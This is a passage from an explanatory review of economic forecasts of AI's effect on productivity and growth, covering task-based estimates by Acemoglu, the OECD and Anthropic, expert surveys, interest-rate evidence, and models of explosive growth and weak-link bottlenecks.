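| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Labour saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three changed together | – | – | 6.8% |

Together the changes raise the estimated gain almost tenfold, to 0.68 percentage points of TFP a year. Aghion and Bunel also give a range from 0.07 points, which is Acemoglu's result, to 1.24 points, nearly eighteen times as much.

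Their second change is the easiest to defend, because the 23% figure reflects costs at the time, and keeping it for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper to use. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

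The other two changes have weaker support, especially in combination. The 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks, and did not weight the results by GDP. The 40% saving is based partly on an experiment in which programmers finished one exercise 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because the exercise was so narrow. A broad definition of exposure includes many tasks where AI helps only a little, but the 40% saving comes from tasks that suited AI well. Multiplying the two therefore applies something close to the best case to a large part of the economy.

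*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a much higher figure, about 20% over ten years, by projecting how savings grow as developers train larger models. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. However, it uses a productivity increase where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% rise in output per hour cuts the time needed for a task by 64%, and using that figure lowers the total to about 7%. The paper also makes no allowance for tasks that aren't worth automating. Applying Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share that are worth automating lowers the total further, to below 2%.

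### Industries and countries

In *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) apply the method industry by industry and let the industries affect one another. Cheaper software and legal services cut costs for the factories that buy them, which adds to the gain. The Baumol effect reduces it. If AI makes accounting cheap and people only want so much of it, they spend what they save on services such as haircuts and nursing care, where productivity barely grows. Those industries become a larger part of the economy and lower its average productivity growth. The loss is greatest when demand hardly responds to prices and workers can't easily move between industries.

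For the United States, Filippucci and colleagues estimate a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. They find that AI would add more if robots extended it to manual work, because progress would then be more even. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the American TFP gain at about 0.3 to 0.7 points in a later review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*.

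Forecasts for the G7 group of large rich economies depend heavily on what each country produces. Finance, software, telecommunications, media and professional services make up about a quarter of the American economy, but only about 15% of the economies of Japan, Italy and Germany. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The low end of each range assumes that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and the high end assumes that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and can also do more.

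The OECD-style estimate assumes a 30% gain on each task and treats it as a saving of every input, because someone who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Acemoglu counts only the labour saved, so he multiplies the gain by 0.57. This difference makes the OECD-style result about 75% larger than his for the same 30% gain.

### Anthropic's estimate from usage data

*Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used Claude to analyze 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task had taken with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

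Anthropic weighted these savings by the time each occupation spends on each task and by the occupation's share of American wages. It assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. If everyone in the relevant jobs adopts the current models within ten years, labour productivity would gain 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP would gain 1.08 points.

Anthropic's forecast differs from Arnon's almost entirely in the saving per task. Anthropic uses a logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem, in which an 80% cut in time counts as ln 5, or about 1.6. A total gain of 0.18 over the decade then implies that AI speeds up work worth only about a tenth of the wage bill, close to the share of GDP that Arnon expects AI to affect.

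In trials people save much less time than this. The 26% rise in completed tasks in the trials at Microsoft and other companies, for example, means about 21% less time per task. The tr
ials and Anthropic's estimate can both be right if people use AI for the work it does best. A programmer who uses it for a third of her work and saves 80% of the time on that third saves 27% overall. Anthropic's calculation assumes that the tasks in its sample are typical of all tasks of the same kind, so it would put her saving at the full 80%.

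The conversations also don't show the work users do afterward. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude but the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the time saved falls from 80% to 47%. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. Claude estimated that teachers took 11 minutes to prepare course material that would otherwise have taken four and a half hours, but a teacher without AI might have reused last year's material.

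Claude's time estimates are another source of error. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual hours. The rank correlation between estimated and actual hours was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Claude did well given that it saw only a short description of each task. But it tended to overestimate the hours, which would inflate the savings, and there was no such test for law, teaching or management.

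Anthropic lowered its estimate in January 2026, after measuring how often Claude succeeds at what people ask. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the new estimate adds 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and less once Anthropic allowed for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often at longer tasks. When businesses ran Claude through its programming interface, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. Anthropic expects the rate in the chat service to fall to 50% only at about 19 hours, because users can correct mistakes along the way, though doing so takes up their time.

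Experience with AI seems to help people use it successfully. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate than others, after allowing for the kind of task. They may have learned to use it better, or early users may have been more skilled to begin with.

Trials are the safer starting point for a forecast because they measure time directly and include the tasks where AI fails. But many of them tested tools that are now several generations old, so they probably understate how much time current tools can save.

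| Forecast | Extra growth a year, percentage points | Horizon | Adoption assumed | Saving assumed on affected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFP** | | | | |
| Acemoglu, US | 0.07 | 10 years | 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour cost |
| Arnon, US | About 0.15 on average, 0.2 at peak | To 2035 | Rising towards 10% of GDP, later 15% | 25% of labour cost, later 40% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, US | 0.25–0.6 | 10 years | Varies by scenario | About 30% of all costs |
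| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 10 years | 30% of tasks | 40% of labour cost |
| Anthropic, November 2025, US | 1.08 | 10 years | Universal, for tasks seen in chats | About 80% of time |
| **Labour productivity** | | | | |
| Filippucci and colleagues, Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 | To 2034 | 15–50% of firms | 30% of all costs |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, US | 0.4–0.9 | 10 years | Varies by scenario | About 30% of all costs |
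| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 0.4–1.3 | To 2034 | 30–60% of firms | 30% of all costs |
| Anthropic, January 2026, US | 1.0–1.2 | 10 years | Universal, for tasks seen in chats | As before, less failures |
| Anthropic, November 2025, US | 1.8 | 10 years | Universal, for tasks seen in chats | About 80% of time |

An older Goldman Sachs forecast is near the top of the labour productivity range. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the bank's economists expected a gain of just under 1.5 points a year in the United States, but their ten-year period starts only once most businesses have adopted AI.

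### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes because it uses today's cost shares. Once a task becomes much cheaper, its share changes, in a direction that depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that account for a fifth of all costs, and workers are free to move to other tasks. If A is the speed-up and σ the elasticity, then

TFP, as a multiple of its earlier level = (0.2 × A^(σ−1) + 0.8)^(1/(σ−1))

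When σ is exactly 1, the expression becomes A^0.2. The table compares the results with the simple product of share and saving.

| Speed-up on affected tasks | Share × saving | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 times | 18% | 34% | 58% | 180% |
| 100 times | 20% | 49% | 151% | 1,980% |

The elasticity makes almost no difference to the gain from a 10% speed-up, which is why Acemoglu can leave it out, but the gain from a hundredfold speed-up depends almost entirely on it. The simple product can never exceed 20% in this example, because nobody can save more than the whole cost of a task. The product understates the gain from large savings as long as people move to where they are needed. If they can't move and the tasks are strong complements, the true gain can be smaller than the simple product.

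So the theorem is a reasonable guide if AI makes a minority of tasks 20% or 40% cheaper. It can't rule out much larger gains if AI does most work at a small fraction of today's cost, because the approximation doesn't hold for changes that large.

### What the forecasts leave out

Even for small changes, the method counts only savings on tasks that people already do. Arnon says his estimate omits new products, new kinds of work, changes in quality and AI's effect on innovation, among other things. A new drug, for example, adds value that the method doesn't count. But if firms use AI to produce worse writing or customer service more cheaply, the formula counts the savings as a gain even though customers may be worse off.

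The method also assumes that work will stay organised as it is now. Anthropic acknowledges that its calculation can't predict how firms will restructure around AI, as they did around electricity and computers.

Historical comparisons automatically include the effects of reorganisation and new products. Aghion and Bunel calculate that labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points a year as electricity spread in the 1920s, and that American growth rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the 1990s. They suggest that AI could bring a similar rise for about a decade. These cases help show what a major technology can do, but they are a small sample of two successes, and choosing them assumes that AI is comparable.

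Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, instead works from trends in spending on software, data and research. He estimates that AI will eventually raise annual labour productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to the abstract of his talk in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. His estimates include capital deepening, and he assumes that the recent growth in such spending is evidence about its returns.

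Most of the forecasts also keep AI's abilities at or near the level of the models studied. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023, and Anthropic's calculation keeps its models at their 2025 level for a decade. Developers have since released much more capable systems, so estimates of exposure and savings based on those years are probably too low.

### The case for caution

Acemoglu's scepticism doesn't depend on the exact values of his inputs. He distinguishes tasks that are easy to learn, because they have a clear measure of success, from tasks that depend on context and have no such measure. A programmer can run tests to check whether software works, but a doctor treating a persistent cough has to weigh the patient's history and may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. In such cases, AI has fewer clear examples to learn from, and people find its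 answers harder to check. Acemoglu thinks AI could help doctors with diagnosis and prescriptions, but only if it becomes much more reliable. If firms automate the easy tasks first, each later step will save less than the early experiments suggest.

Some evidence supports him. Humlum and Vestergaard found in Danish administrative records that chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). Demirer and colleagues also found that the gain from AI shrank between written code and released software.

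*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* also notes that researchers have rarely estimated how gains change as AI spreads to harder tasks and less suitable firms, so Acemoglu's prediction of diminishing returns is plausible but unproven. His figure of 0.07 points a year now looks too low, because it excludes many partly exposed tasks and assumes no fall in the cost of using AI. Correcting only those two inputs, with Arnon's 40% for exposure and Aghion and Bunel's 50% for tasks worth automating, gives a TFP gain of 3.1% over the decade, or about 0.3 points a year. This is near the low end of the OECD range, and firms would have to adopt AI quickly to achieve the full gain within ten years.

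### What economists and forecasters expect

Experts answering a survey can allow for everything the formula leaves out, but their answers don't show how they did so. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the median forecast was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher, though AI need not account for all of the difference.

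The economists reached this moderate figure without assuming that AI would stall. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can run research laboratories with some human help, and 14% to a rapid one, in which it surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. When asked to assume rapid progress, they predicted GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, with about 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

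The effect on productivity in that scenario is larger than the effect on GDP, because fewer people would be working. About 62% of American adults are in the labour force today. If that share fell to 55% over 25 years, the number of workers relative to the population would shrink by about 0.5% a year, so output per worker would have to grow that much faster to produce the same GDP.

Growth of 3.5% is far above current trends but even further below the explosive growth that some models of full automation predict. The survey shows that explosive growth is a minority view among respondents, but it is weaker evidence that the minority is wrong. Good forecasters have earned their reputations on questions settled within months or a few years, and economists have no experience of machines that can do most human work.

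### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake when they bet on future growth, so some economists look for their expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, lenders can demand more, and long-term real rates rise. In the standard model of saving,

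real interest rate ≈ impatience + (γ × expected growth of consumption per person)

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% implies a rate of 21%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. They argued that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates were far below the levels either belief would imply, so they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy, for better or worse, within about thirty years.

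This is reasonable evidence against the idea that investors are confident of explosive growth soon, but it is weak evidence about whether they see a smaller chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within thirty years they will be so rich that an extra dollar means almost nothing to them. A thirty-year bond is then worth about 10% less to them, and its annual yield rises by only about 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move yields by that much. Interest rates can't settle the argument between Acemoglu and Anthropic either, because a difference of 1 percentage point in expected growth would be just as hard to detect.

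AI may also affect interest rates in ways that the simple model ignores. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more, and uncertainty might make people want safe assets, both of which would lower rates. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, the typical saver would have no reason to expect a richer future. But heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if the investment turns out badly.

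Markets can also be slow to reflect what a few investors believe. Someone who is sure that rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before being proved right, and few people have enough money to move the market alone. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who expects rapid change therefore has an opportunity to profit, but should doubt their own view because that opportunity still exists.

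In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether great wealth or catastrophe. It's impossible to tell which from yields alone, and because there were few releases, other news in the same weeks could have affected the result.

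## Growth when machines can do most or all work

The ten-year forecasts assume that AI will make today's work cheaper, with people still doing most of it. If machines could do nearly all work, including research and manual labour, an economy could manufacture workers much as it now manufactures trucks. Standard growth models then predict growth many times faster than 2% a year. Economists broadly agree on this logic but disagree about how long people would remain essential to some tasks and how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

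### Workers that an economy can buy

Investment normally has diminishing returns. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth truck and very little from its eleventh. For the same reason, a country that only adds equipment eventually stops growing, so lasting growth in income per person has to come from better technology.

Now suppose the firm can also buy a machine that drives as well as a person. It can add trucks and drivers together, and the eleventh truck is worth as much as the tenth. Let K be the value of all equipment, including machine workers, and let each dollar of it yield *a* dollars of output a year. Then

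output = a × K

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × a) − share of equipment that wears out each year

A rich country today reinvests about 20% of its output, loses about 5% of its equipment to wear each year and produces roughly 35 cents a year per dollar of equipment. That gives growth of 2%. If machine workers were cheap and useful enough for each dollar of equipment to produce $1.75 a year, growth would be 30%. Today, extra investment lowers output per dollar of equipment because workers are scarce. An economy that can buy machine workers does not have this problem, so its growth rate would stay constant at the higher level.

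The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more valuable. Later they compete for most jobs, growth speeds up at least tenfold, and wages eventually fall along with the price of computers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tried to work out how cheap a machine worker would have to be. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30% in a year. With no technological progress at all, their model passes that threshold if

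cost of a machine worker ≤ (share of output saved)^(10/7) × $150,000

A common estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By one calculation, chips and electricity for that much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, would be enough.

However, this result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, also a credible estimate, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices, but they expect the cost of computing to halve about every two and a half years. At that pace, the cost would fall tenfold in just over eight years.

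AI needs a robot to do manual work, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000. Adding that to the $15,000 raises the required saving rate to about 83%, which no country could sustain. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the argument is clearly weaker for construction than for office work.

Another difficulty is that adding machine workers would not add consumers, so output could double only if each person consumed or invested twice as much. Past growth in total output came partly from larger populations, which needed more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this makes explosive growth harder unless AI also speeds up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

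### More workers, more ideas

If machine workers also do research, growth can keep accelerating. In a simple version of the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use,

output = technology × K^β

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ / (technology)^φ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher λ means extra research effort achieves more, and a higher φ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as technology advances. The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. If research effort doubles permanently, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). The exponent β is 1 if doubling all equipment and machine workers doubles output.

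Growth becomes superexponential when

λ/φ + β > 1

American data suggest that λ/φ is about 0.32, so with β at 1 the sum is 1.32. Doubling both the machines and the research effort then multiplies output by about 2.5, which leaves more to reinvest in the next round. Each doubling of output takes about 20% less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes eight and the third a little over six, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 50 years. An economy can't become infinite, so the mathematics shows only that growth would accelerate until some limit that the model omits slowed it, which would have to happen within those 50 years.

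Economists have known about this property of growth models for some time. Trammell and Korinek reviewed it in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020). Aghion, Jones and Jones found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite history in support. For most of the past, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth slowly accelerated over thousands of years. In the twentieth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. Machine workers would restore the earlier feedback, because an economy could again use extra output to add workers who produce ideas. The theory fits the broad pattern, but estimates of output in ancient times are unreliable, and some historians give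 more credit to culture and institutions than to population.

### The weak-link reply

These models assume that machines can replace people in every task, or close to it. Aghion and colleagues warned that growth may instead depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The formula that linked code to finished software was one case of the constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important tasks with outputs M and H, the general form is

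output = (½ × M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

output = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

In a hypothetical building firm, half the staff design houses and half build them. M is design and H is construction, and both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then makes design unlimited and free, so 1/M falls to zero and output rises to 2 × H. If the designers leave and construction stays at 1, output only doubles. If all the designers become equally good builders, H rises to 2 and output quadruples, but further improvements in design software can't raise it any more.

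By the same reasoning, if machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). If all the people and equipment that the machines free up move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The table uses an elasticity σ of 0.3.

| Share of costs that machines take over | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
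|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The first column uses a formula from Jones and Tonetti's working paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They use it to show that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by at most 2% if σ is no higher than 0.5, and that unlimited machines for all mental work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. The second column uses a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu. The two columns give nearly the same result for software, but differ tenfold once machines do 90% of the work. Because people take time to retrain, the first column is a better guide to the early years and the second to the long run.

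Weak links therefore limit output, but the limit may be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even a one-off gain could pass their 30% threshold if it came quickly. With an elasticity of one-third, automating 90% of tasks raises output about 32-fold in their formula. That is growth of 41% a year if spread over ten years, or 9% a year over forty. They consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because it assumes unlimited machine labour. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million machine workers.

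### Automation since 1950

To find out how much weak links have mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti separated past TFP growth into the contribution of machines and the contribution of everything else. In their model, each task uses either people or machines, and a firm switches when machines become the cheaper option. At the moment of switching the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people barely do. This gives

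TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers improvements in people's own performance and anything else that raises productivity across all tasks. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start from the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, a measure of how much more effective each hour of work has become. In American private business, it grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation contributes to this growth because people who no longer do one task can concentrate on the others. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this contributed 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year, slightly more than the total of 2.3%. Baseline growth was therefore about zero, and nearly all TFP growth came from machines improving faster than people.

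The figures in the table are annual. The last two columns show the minimum amount by which machine productivity must have outpaced human productivity on individual tasks.

| Sector | TFP growth | Remaining human tasks automated | Machines' lead, percentage points | Lead if automation was half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
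| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 |

Machines' lead is more than three points in every sector. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but with less and less effect on total output.

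The last column shows how much the results depend on the estimated pace of automation, which is the weakest part of the study. Jones and Tonetti got this estimate by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge what fraction of each task machines were doing in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. If the true pace was half the estimate, machines' lead in private business almost disappears. The method also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

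Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed between drafts. The January 2026 version put machines' lead at five points or more, using a slightly different comparison, and the 29 March version reduced it to three. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their conclusions, reports that by July they had lowered the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.2, which makes weak links more restrictive. The general finding that machines have improved faster than people is more reliable than any exact figure.

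### Slow growth, then an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They assume returns to research of one-third, almost the same value as Erdil and Besiroglu use, so the two papers differ mainly over weak links.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with a constant growth rate. In Jones's slides from May 2026, that gain is about 15%. The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually do everything. If they do, growth explodes, meaning that income becomes infinite at a finite date. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. For the next 75 years, though,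 these two futures look the same, so no one could tell from economic data which one was coming.

The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In the March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides show 13% growth by 2040. This scenario puts growth in 2020 at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it illustrates a break with the past rather than a forecast from current data.

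Which path the economy follows depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. In the case where human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear,

long-run growth rate = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below 1. When it is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With population growth of 1%, a value of 0.95 means that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. A value of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. The formula is extremely sensitive near 1, and the historical estimates are not precise enough to distinguish these cases. If past automation was half as fast as Deep Research judged, Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for estimating Φ gives about 0.57, and long-run growth of only 1.3%.

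The slow start is a more robust result than the long-run growth rate, because in both simulations growth starts more slowly than a model without weak links would predict.

### How quickly the last tasks go

Small differences in the pattern of automation have very large effects later. Suppose that σ is 0.5, machines can do an unlimited amount of each automated task, and people move freely to the tasks that remain. If people still do a share f of the tasks, output is 1/f² times its starting level.

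If machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks every year, growth averages 2.8% a year while the share of tasks left to people falls from 100% to 50%. It averages about 8% while that share falls from 50% to 10%, and 32% in the five years after that. Erdil and Besiroglu use this kind of pattern to argue that even steady automation ends in explosive growth, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate. But if machines take over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at about 4% forever. The two patterns are hard to tell apart at first.

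The Deep Research estimates of past automation fit the second pattern better. People did 67% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The human share fell by roughly a third in each period, and by fewer percentage points each time.

Bayesian Investor objects that history is a poor guide because earlier machines each did one job, while AI can transfer what it learns from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they barely reflect recent AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because human labour would no longer be the weak link. The post suggests that Jones and Tonetti's own model would predict similar growth if it assumed such robots, so most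 of the disagreement is about when they will arrive.

The evidence for a date as early as 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor cites two research projects on robot dexterity and the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has been measured mainly on software work. Impressive demonstrations can precede widespread use by decades. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still at an early stage more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

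Erdil and Besiroglu take a position between these two, based on how much computing power different tasks might require. At the largest gap they consider plausible, AI that can do everything would need ten billion times as much computing power as AI that noticeably affects the economy. They think better chips, better algorithms and more spending would close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. This estimate is reasonable if computing power is the main obstacle, but less convincing for tasks that require fine manual skill or legal permission.

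Slow automation may not rule out explosive growth. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model in *Data-Driven Automation*, the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly, yet growth still explodes as capital accumulates, while wages stagnate in the long run. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which output can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These models show that bottlenecks alone don't rule out explosive growth, but neither shows that the real economy meets the necessary conditions.

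### Energy, land and equipment

If robots could do all manual work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, but the robots would still need materials, power and space. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as the world uses. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand roughly 70-fold. Even if output could grow only as fast as the built-up area, it could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before the land ran out.

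These figures show that total resources don't rule out a burst of explosive growth, but they are little guide to how fast people or robots could build the power stations, mines and factories needed to use those resources. The best precedent for rapid construction is China, where output grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by about 15% in the best years. Explosive growth means 30% a year, twice that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help bring that about, but China was copying technologies that already existed elsewhere and could import equipment, whereas the world as a whole would have nobody to import from.

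An unforeseen limit might also appear. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since agriculture began, and in that time one major new bottleneck has emerged, the limit on how fast populations grow. From this record, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure after considering specific limits. The 40% estimate rests on a single historical event, so it can't justify much confidence either way.

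### Laws, trust and human preference

Governments could also keep people in essential jobs. They might require a human judge or doctor, restrict the training of very large AI models, or limit the data that developers can use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the rewards for breaking them would be enormous. The main precedent they cite is Britain, where smugglers defeated the government's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country.

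That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about whether a government can slow its use at home, where hospitals and courts generally obey the law. If all the major economies kept similar restrictions for domestic reasons, world growth could stay well below 30% without any treaty.

Companies may keep people in charge even where the law doesn't require it, if they can't rely on AI to do what they intend. If people had to do or supervise 25% of tasks for this reason, and the elasticity were one-third, unlimited machines in all the other tasks would raise output eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is 23% a year, just short of Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. They consider a human share this large unlikely to last, but they list unreliable AI among the objections they can't dismiss.

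Customers might also prefer that people do some kinds of work. Someone who pays to watch a footballer or hear a live singer is partly paying for a human performance, which robots can't provide however much they improve. Jones expects such experiences to matter more as people grow richer. They would slow measured growth if they took up a large and rising share of spending. Erdil and Besiroglu give this argument little weight because they think it underestimates how well a capable AI could provide what people want. Their answer seems right for most goods and routine services, but less convincing for care, teaching and entertainment, where the relationship may be much of what the customer is buying.

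After weighing these objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about one half. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Several of the objections also depend on the same unknown, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is very low, most of them become stronger at once.

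### Two simulations of AI workers

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work and do research. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware. Agent World's output is

output = K^α × (technology × (human workers + ω × AI workers))^(1−α)

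where K here is ordinary capital, α is its share of output, and ω is the number of people whose work one AI can do, between 1 and 10. The plus sign matters most. It makes people and AI perfect substitutes, so the economy has no weak links.

Sytsma ran the model many times with different inputs. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6 points, and its output in 2045 was on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World. A few extreme runs raise this last average a lot. The typical result is closer to 1.7 times, which is what a lead of 2.6 points a year produces over 20 years. In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

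The results depend most on how many AI workers a unit of computing can support, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold, and on the share of output that the economy invests in computing. An economy with no weak links still grows at a moderate pace in most runs because computing is too scarce or too expensive for AI workers to outnumber people quickly.

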